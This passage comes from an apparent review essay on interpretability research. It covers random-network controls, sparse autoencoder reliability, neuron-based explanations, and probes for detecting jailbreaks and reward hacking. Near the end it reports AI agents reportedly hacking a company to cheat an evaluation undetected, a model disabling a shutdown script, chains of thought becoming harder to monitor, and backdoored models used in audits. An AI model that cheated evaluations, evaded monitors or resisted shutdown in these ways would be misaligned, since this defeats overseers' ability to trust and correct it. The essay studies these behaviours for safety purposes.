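Both readings fit the evidence, because Gao is describing how good the best explanations are and the skeptics are describing how large the explained models are. AlgZoo is less damning than it first appears, because ARC's standard for an explanation is much stricter than Gao's, and the circuits in GPT-2 small and the sparse transformers would not meet it either. But the skeptics are right that size and rigour have not yet improved together on an ordinary model. A bridge from a sparse model to a large dense one would change that if it yielded a circuit that passed causal scrubbing, especially for a behaviour such as deception or refusal, which Gao and colleagues name as possible targets. If several more years of work produced cleaner circuits only in models built for the purpose, the skeptics' reading would be hard to reject.

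## Tests of whether the parts found are real

The circuit studies measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers, but not whether the same methods would have produced a convincing explanation of a network that had learned nothing. Researchers can check this fairly easily by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, repeating the whole analysis, and seeing whether they still find something.

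A well-known neuroscience experiment shows why this matters. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Activity at some spots in its brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for the large number of spots a scan covers. If each spot has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck, testing 1,000 of them will give about 50 false discoveries.

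*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a version of the language model BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and a simple probe also did better than guessing. A standard statistical correction deals with weak correlations like these, but it is harder to deal with results that are far above chance yet hardly better than those from a randomised network.

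A simple way to detect such cases is to apply a method to $N$ randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{N + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the trained network's score and $s_i$ is the score of copy $i$. Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 80 percent of the time on the trained network and 70 to 76 percent of the time on 99 randomised copies. Then $p$ is 0.01, so the difference is probably not luck. But guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so most of the probe's 30-point advantage over guessing does not come from what the network learned in training.

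### Saliency maps and a neuron in BERT

Controls of this kind revealed two of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list in AI Frontiers. The older one concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence an image classifier's output. Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in a classifier's layers and drew the maps again. Because this erased what the classifier had learned, a map of that learning should have changed greatly. Maps from one popular technique, Guided Backpropagation, stayed much the same, probably because they mostly traced edges in the image.

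One reply is that saliency maps fall outside Chris Olah's original definition of mechanistic interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also classes them separately, as "feature attribution". The reply is fair, but it only helps if mechanistic methods do better on the same control, and often they don't. The paper cites reports that several of these methods produce plausible explanations of random networks, including probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches, and even methods that test an explanation by intervening on the network.

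The second failure is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it concerns a single neuron in a trained BERT model. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the sentences that most strongly activated the neuron showed different patterns depending on which dataset they searched.

Suppose a neuron responds a little to dates, place names and lists. In an encyclopedia, the sentences that activate it most might all be about battles, while in a set of restaurant reviews they might all give opening hours. A researcher with only one of these datasets would confidently give the neuron a misleading name. The neuron could still have a consistent function, but the top examples from one dataset would not reveal it.

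### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the randomisation test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several random versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the mean and spread of each original matrix. Another was the model before any training.

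They trained SAEs on all of these networks and took 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it. To score a description, they marked tokens in other passages and asked the language model which marks fitted the description. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored worse for the smallest.

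The researchers also included a control in which the scoring should fail. They used the trained model but gave each token a new random list of starting numbers every time it appeared. Scores fell nearly to chance. This helps explain the main result. A random network still turns the word "Texas" into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and the description "the word Texas" will score well. A high score shows that a feature tracks something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it.

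Features from trained networks do look different when researchers measure something else. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that is active only on "Texas" has $H = 0$, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has $H = 3$. In the trained models this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports only small similarities between the features of a trained 70-million-weight Pythia model and those of a randomised copy.

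So SAEs do pick up something that comes from training, but the usual scores are poor evidence of it. This is a problem for earlier work that relied on high scores to show that SAE features were meaningful, but much less so for studies that also intervened on the features and changed the model's answers as predicted.

### One model, several dictionaries

If an SAE discovers a fixed set of concepts in a model, then training it twice should give roughly the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random numbers with which training began. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. The problem appeared in three language models and with several SAE designs.

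A feature that one SAE learns and another doesn't may still be real. One SAE might have a single feature for Texas while another has separate features for Texas cities and Texas politics. Both sets could be useful, but they can't both be the list of concepts the model uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one practical way to divide up the activations. That is enough for researchers who want a useful tool, but those who want a complete list of the model's parts need more.

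Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four leading types of SAE on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a true feature as found if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

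When all the features were equally common, the top-$k$ SAE found 99.9 percent of them. The other three types found almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the data. In a more realistic version of the test, where some features were much rarer, top-$k$ found 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features. If a model seldom shows the behaviour that safety researchers are looking for, rare features are the ones they would most regret missing.

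Top-$k$ did best here, although Paulo and Belrose had found it less consistent between runs than an older design. Consistency and accuracy are evidently separate problems. The artificial features were independent of one another, while real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make the task harder.

### How random is a random dictionary?

The same team then compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one restricted version, the dictionary directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder's weights were random, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each feature. A less restricted version let the dictionary directions change, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

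If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, the handicapped versions should do much worse. On average, ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted their features, and handicapped ones scored 0.87. When the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and handicapped ones 0.69. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by luck. In the last test, which was causal, the researchers swapped in features from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The handicapped version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

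These comparisons are less damning than they look, because the mild handicap leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can turn far enough to reach

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with a concept that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a great deal of learning. The strictly random versions did fall behind on some tests. With fixed directions, the causal score dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAE accounted for 58 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary one. But on detecting concepts, an SAE with entirely random directions matched the ordinary one at 0.70 in one comparison.

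Even the strict versions trained one half of the SAE, so none was wholly random. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs as such, and suggest that any new design should clearly beat these baselines. They did not try the controls on transcoders, which are related to SAEs and were used to build the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Interventions on the original model give those graphs some independent support, but the study does not show how a half-random transcoder would have done.

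### Goodfire's case for neurons

Researchers can avoid the problems of learned dictionaries by studying neurons directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. He and Olah had helped persuade them to do so. In 2019 the two found a circuit in an image model where a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons, which they took as a sign that the network was storing the car signal there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

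Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on network size. If superposition comes from a lack of room, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He trained improved versions of the same image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this didn't happen. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while those in the large versions covered particular kinds of car. The result challenges the superposition account of image models, though a language model has to handle a much wider range of concepts.

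Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and about another 7 percent have two related jobs. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what is regarded as a single thing.

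That second judgement needs a control. Cammarata explains many apparently mixed neurons as natural growth. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". According to *Media Monitor*, he thinks a neuron in an old example responded to both cats and cars because they share a V shape. These accounts may be right, but people are good at finding a link between almost any two things. A useful control would measure how often the same observers found a link between the top examples of two neurons paired at random. Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

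*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents Goodfire's detailed evidence, which comes from the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, so its MLPs consist of many blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

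The paper claims that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To test sparsity, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. To see what each neuron does, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

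To test predictability, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they gave to a separate judge model. Given a description, the judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most the procedure could undo. Using the descriptions, a model could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

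The 95 percent result is the weakest of these because SAE features from random networks also do well on such tests, and the partly random dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' study scored almost as high as ordinary ones. The 73 percent result is more persuasive because it depends on what the neuron does inside the model, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

The natural control is to study random directions, each a mixture of many neurons, in the same way as individual neurons. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons should be easier to explain than random directions. If they weren't, there would be little reason to treat them as the basic parts. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their three headline figures don't measure how neurons compare with those baselines.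 The 95 percent figure, for example, comes from comparing a neuron's passages with random text.

### Replies to Goodfire

The sparsity figure comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the same thing in 23 open models. It allowed the loss to rise by 2.9 percent and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

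A falling share suggests that larger models have more specialised neurons, but following everything a model does to produce one token takes longer as the model grows. Much smaller sets of neurons may be enough to explain a single answer, and inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

The reply also points out that Goodfire's model has one expert that processes every token, and that the test left it untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 percent in the original test. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same rise in loss.

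A neuron in an expert may look selective only because the router has already sorted the tokens. As another control, inneratom-ai ignored the router in two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends less on what the token is. It also plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim.

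A different reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), returns to the problem with the BERT neuron. It argues that a lot depends on which texts Goodfire used, since interpretability is meant to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, odd tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would.

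### What neurons write

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program, reached a similar conclusion to Goodfire's by looking mainly at what neurons contribute. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w_i$, and on input $h$ it adds that vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a_i(h)$. Leaving out constant offsets, the MLP's whole output is the sum of these contributions:

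$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

A neuron might therefore respond to many kinds of text and still have the same effect on the model's output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the score of "John" both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output explains why it responds to both.

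In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) go on to use neurons as detectors and steering tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

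The 1 percent figure concerns what a neuron contributes on a given occasion, so it doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. It also depends on a person or an automated method deciding which concepts are unrelated, and it doesn't explain why the neuron became active, as a full explanation would need to. Still, it supports Goodfire's view with a different kind of evidence, and the researchers tested their ideas by changing the model.

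### A new start or another change of unit

If these findings hold, they remove one of the main obstacles to ambitious interpretability. The sum above leaves nothing out, whereas an SAE or transcoder only approximates the model. Neurons are also a fixed, finite set, so two teams studying the same model will start from the same list, and AI agents could divide up the work. Amodei's estimate that even a small model may contain a billion concepts would be less discouraging if those concepts were combinations of far fewer readable neurons.

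An exact list of parts is still only a start. It covers the MLPs but not attention, and Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If most of the important computation depends on how thousands of neurons work together, describing each one well could leave the model's behaviour about as hard to predict as before.

Skeptics may also feel they have seen this before. Researchers began with neurons, moved to SAE features when neurons looked too tangled to interpret, then to transcoders, and have now returned to neurons. Each change came with impressive examples, and the controls that cast doubt on SAEs arrived more than a year after the most celebrated results. Proponents can reply that researchers should change their basic unit when the evidence goes against it, and that Goodfire's critics took only weeks to run their controls.

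Skeptics would have good reason to think this return to neurons is different if researchers wrote descriptions of neurons in advance and those descriptions predicted a model's behaviour on the strange inputs testingthewaters lists. The evidence would be even stronger if descriptions of random directions failed on the same inputs. If the random directions did nearly as well, proponents would have to concede that neurons have the same problem as the dictionaries they were supposed to replace.

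## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

A feature or neuron can pass every control and still have no practical use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and skeptics such as Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore want researchers to choose a task that matters outside interpretability and compare a method that uses the model's internal parts with a baseline, the simpler method an engineer would otherwise use. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed worse than the baseline in several prominent comparisons of this kind in 2025.

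### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. They expected SAE-based detectors to work well on disguises that were not in the training data. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should respond to the harmful intent. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it might rely on incidental details of the training examples.

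They used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, and trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks attached, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, for example because the user quoted a dangerous request and asked how many words it contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

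Each detector was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the hardest test. Single SAE features generally did worse, even on the training prompts. Combining five or more features closed most of the gap, but these detectors lost more accuracy on the new disguises than the ordinary probe did. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

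The researchers also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on the hardest test. The reconstruction seems to lose some of the information a detector needs to recognise harm when it is presented in an unfamiliar way.

The baseline scored 0.999, so SAEs had almost no room to beat it on this task. The researchers are also unsure why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly, or these SAEs may have missed some of the concepts.

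### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they ranked SAE features by how differently the features responded to the two kinds of example:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \text{no}]\,\big|$$

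Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and each average covers the training examples with that answer. The researchers kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and fitted a probe to them. They compared this probe with five standard machine-learning methods applied to the raw activations.

The researchers asked whether SAE probes would help an engineer who already had the five standard methods. The engineer picks whichever method does best on validation data held back for this purpose, and the researchers then score that choice on separate test data. An extra method can make the result worse. If the best standard probe scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on the test, the engineer picks the SAE probe and loses 0.02.

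With plenty of data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, or flipping up to half the labels at random. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than an ordinary probe on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

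One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE probe relied on eight features, including one for living rooms but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on the altered text by 0.024. SAE features make it possible to find and correct a fault like this, but a probe that uses a few readable features can evidently learn accidental patterns too.

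Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had been more hopeful about SAE probes in an earlier post, originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" The probes' advantage faded when they improved the baselines. SAE probes did better when they combined each feature's readings over all the tokens in a text, which helps when the evidence is spread out. But a standard probe that learned which tokens to attend to removed most of that advantage. Anthropic researchers had found something similar in 2024 with detectors for bioweapons questions. Features helped in a few situations, but raw activations were a strong and much simpler baseline.

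*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an SAE does on tasks people care about. Much of the work on SAE design had aimed to reduce that error.

### Steering and the AxBench dispute

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. One of the authors is Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against skeptics, so this was not a hostile test. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

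$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "baseball" until the text is incoherent.

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, finetuning (training the model further) came second, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text. A direction made by subtracting one average activation from another, as is done to make a simple steering vector, had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.695 for SAEs.

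Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the SAEs did worse at steering partly because their features were badly labeled. The earlier study chose features using descriptions written by language models on Neuronpedia, a public website. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users tag by topic. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, kept the 50 best matches from each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a kind of finetuning that takes less compute, had in Wu and colleagues' results, though prompting still did better overall.

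This is a real improvement, and the method also worked on a layer that the researchers had not used while developing it. But they changed the test to use only the 50 topics on which the tool works best, and an engineer who wants a model to mention a particular topic can't limit themselves to those. The new labels were also simpler, which probably explains why prompting scored higher too. The figure for LoRA came from the original study, which used harder concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new test.

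Jørgensen and Hansen's more convincing evidence is that features and prompts were about equally good at getting the model to write about the intended concept. A feature selected only because it was active on the right posts usually also caused the model to write about that topic, which is evidence that the feature's label is correct. They think this result matters more to researchers than to companies, and call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model that can already follow instructions.

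### Neurons without any training

Shone and Dunlap tested ordinary neurons against other methods, comparing their requirements as well as their scores. SAEs need a long training run, and probes and steering vectors need labelled examples, whereas neurons are already in the model. In open models, the researchers had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions, and what they contribute to the output.

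These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Whether they are the better choice for detection depends on whether the engineer has labelled examples. A company with thousands of labelled conversations should probably train a classifier. For a new kind of misuse with no labelled examples, the relevant comparison is with keyword search, which the neurons generally outperformed.

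Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Engineers usually judge these methods by how badly the model then answers questions about the subject. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with making models forget hazardous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that a low score is weak evidence of forgetting. It is also a case where a simple measure of behaviour is misleading and examining the model's internals helps to correct it.

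### Cheap probes as monitors

The DeepMind researchers were surprised by how well the ordinary probe did, and expected such probes to have many practical uses. The main attraction is that probes need little computation. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe needs about 3,584 multiplications per token. A second model of the same size would need roughly 9 billion to process the same token, about 2.5 million times as many.

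Companies have begun to use this advantage. Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse, after its researchers found that existing designs trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Anthropic has built probes into a system that screens conversations with Claude for jailbreaks. Researchers at both companies combine probes with a slower language-model classifier that examines suspicious cases. If the probe sends 5 percent of conversations to the classifier, the company saves about 95 percent of what it would spend running the classifier on all of them. The classifier can also reject many of the probe's false alarms.

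Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. According to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without being caught. Goodfire's researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it in real time.

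The title makes a stronger claim than a probe alone can support, because a signal can accompany cheating even if the model doesn't use that signal. An engineer may not care about this distinction, since a probe is useful as a monitor if it catches cheating that someone reading the agent's actions would miss, or catches the same cheating for less money.

Skeptics can accept these practical successes and still doubt reverse-engineering. The successes support work on model internals, but many of them came from probes, the simple baseline that outperformed SAEs. A probe is a standard classifier applied to a model's activations, and building one doesn't require finding a circuit.

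### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers can only train a probe for something they have thought to label, whereas an SAE may reveal features they did not expect. When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, they were surprised to find a feature for question marks near the top. The harmful prompts in their data were all instructions, so every question was harmless, and a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The researchers doubt that they would have noticed this from ordinary probing alone. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the SAEs had helped to improve the data on which the ordinary probe then outperformed them.

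Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A single SAE feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's official labels, because so many of those labels were wrong. But they could find the same kinds of problem without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most. So SAEs may save researchers time here without revealing anything that simpler tools couldn't.

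Google DeepMind still rates SAEs highly for exploration. Its team points to the discovery that language models internally represent whether they know facts about a person or place, which researchers had not set out to find. The team advises using SAEs to explore, then building a dataset and using simpler methods once there is something definite to study.

Newer tools for exploration produce text instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilt activation less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. But training does not directly require the text to be true, and the researchers check important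 findings by other means.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) avoids part of this problem by training a model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone can check such a passage by running it through the original model. In tests on Qwen3.6-27B, these passages reproduced new activations better than natural language autoencoders did, and better than the simple baseline of searching existing text for passages that activate the direction. The trained model's passages also activated 89 percent of SAE features that it had not seen in training, and it was about as good as natural language autoencoders at identifying the concepts behind steering vectors.

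Most of these measures would interest only people who already care about directions in activation space. Another of Feng's tests, on models with hidden backdoors, is easier for an outsider to judge. The tool identified the behavior caused by the backdoor more often than text search did. For several languages and subjects, however, the text search covered only 10 million tokens. Tigges and colleagues compared their model-written passages with a collection a thousand times that size, and a search of that much text would be a much harder test for Feng's method.

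### When reading the reasoning is enough

Google DeepMind's study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script shows that complicated tools are sometimes unnecessary. Reading the model's chain of thought and rewording the prompt were enough to explain the behaviour and stop it.

This result shows that one important question could be answered with little effort. It doesn't show how interpretability methods would have compared, because nobody ran an SAE or a circuit search on the same problem. The answer depended on a readable and reasonably honest chain of thought, and Lindsey gives reasons to expect chains of thought to be less readable and honest in future. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than its predecessors at working out answers without writing down the steps. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that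 of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same internal method could therefore work less well than reading the chain of thought on one model and better on the next, even if the method itself hadn't improved. Starting with the simplest method still makes sense, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each new generation of models. They would also want the internal tools ready before the simple method stopped working.

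### Objections to judging by tasks

Some advocates of basic research object to these comparisons altogether, because scientists often can't predict what a discovery will be useful for. Early comparisons can also be unfair to new methods. Neural networks performed worse than hand-designed systems in image recognition for years, and a strict requirement to beat baselines might have ended that research before 2012, when they began to outperform those systems decisively. Researchers have refined logistic regression, the method behind most probes, for decades, while SAEs for language models were about two years old when it outperformed them.

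The DeepMind team replies that its two-week rule limits curiosity without forbidding it. The team argues that even if transformative AI is 20 years away, long projects usually break down into shorter steps, and researchers who test each step will learn faster. This seems right for most projects, but it doesn't fully answer the example of neural networks, whose supporters persisted through a long run of defeats. A field probably needs a few people who ignore the rule. It is harder to justify most researchers ignoring it, because persisting feels the same whether or not the idea is good.

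Another worry is Goodhart's law, since a high score can be misleading. In Smith and colleagues' data, a detector could have earned a nearly perfect AUC for "harmful intent" just by detecting question marks. AxBench scores can also mislead because a language model assigns them. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the requested topic but scored zero on that criterion.

The DeepMind team's remedy is to keep checking for such failures, for example with data from another source. Smith and colleagues tested their detectors on new jailbreaks, which changed what they learned, because several detectors had looked almost equally good on familiar data. Goodhart's law also applies to people who avoid practical tasks, because the reconstruction error that SAE researchers had worked hard to reduce was also a proxy.

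Besides narrow engineering jobs, the tasks can include tests of understanding. The DeepMind team suggests several, such as extracting knowledge that a model has learned to refuse to share, or building an input by hand that should fool the model if an explanation is correct. The claim that refusal depends on a single direction can be tested by removing that direction and checking whether the model answers harmful requests. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used their circuit for indirect objects to predict correctly which extra sentence would confuse GPT-2 small. But they conceded that someone could have found the same sentence without the circuit, so tests of understanding need a baseline too.

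### How much a defeat should count

People who accept all these results can still disagree about what follows, because they had different expectations. The effect of a defeat on someone's confidence depends on how likely that defeat would be if the research programme were sound:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{loss})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{loss})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{loss} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

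Suppose, with invented numbers, that two researchers are each 50 percent confident that SAE research is sound, and that both expect SAEs to lose to a simpler method 90 percent of the time if it is not. One is a pragmatist who thinks a sound method should already be useful, and so expects SAEs to lose only 30 percent of the time if the research is sound. After one loss, the pragmatist's confidence drops to 25 percent. The other sees SAEs as an early step towards full understanding and expects them to lose 80 percent of the time even if the research is sound, so that researcher's confidence drops only to 47 percent.

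When a simpler method outperforms an interpretability method, skeptics have almost all they need to make their case. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the resources that interpretability consumes, and a method that does the job better with fewer resources is direct evidence of waste. Proponents of full understanding can answer that the winning probe explains nothing about how the model recognises harm, even if it flags harmful requests with an AUC of 0.999.

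Several losses to simpler methods are stronger evidence against SAEs than one would be, but weaker than their number suggests, because the studies overlap. Smith and colleagues considered their own result too weak to justify a change of direction, and gave SAE research lower priority because of the pattern across several groups. Their trial, the main experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the AxBench study all used SAEs from the same public collection, Gemma Scope, and the first two had authors in common. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with different SAEs on a Llama model, which makes it less likely that one flawed collection explains everything.

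Proponents of full understanding have more reason to worry about the probe that Smith and colleagues trained on SAE reconstructions. Whether or not SAEs are practical, the probe's lower score on new disguises suggests that the SAE left out something the model had represented, which a complete explanation can't do. Neurons avoid this problem within the MLPs, but Shone and Dunlap's neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at detection, although their method used no labelled examples.

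## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

People who check a new model for hidden problems often don't know what they are looking for, so they can't train a probe for it as engineers can for harmful requests. A scan that met Anthropic's 2027 goal would have to work without that knowledge. To test whether this can be done, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

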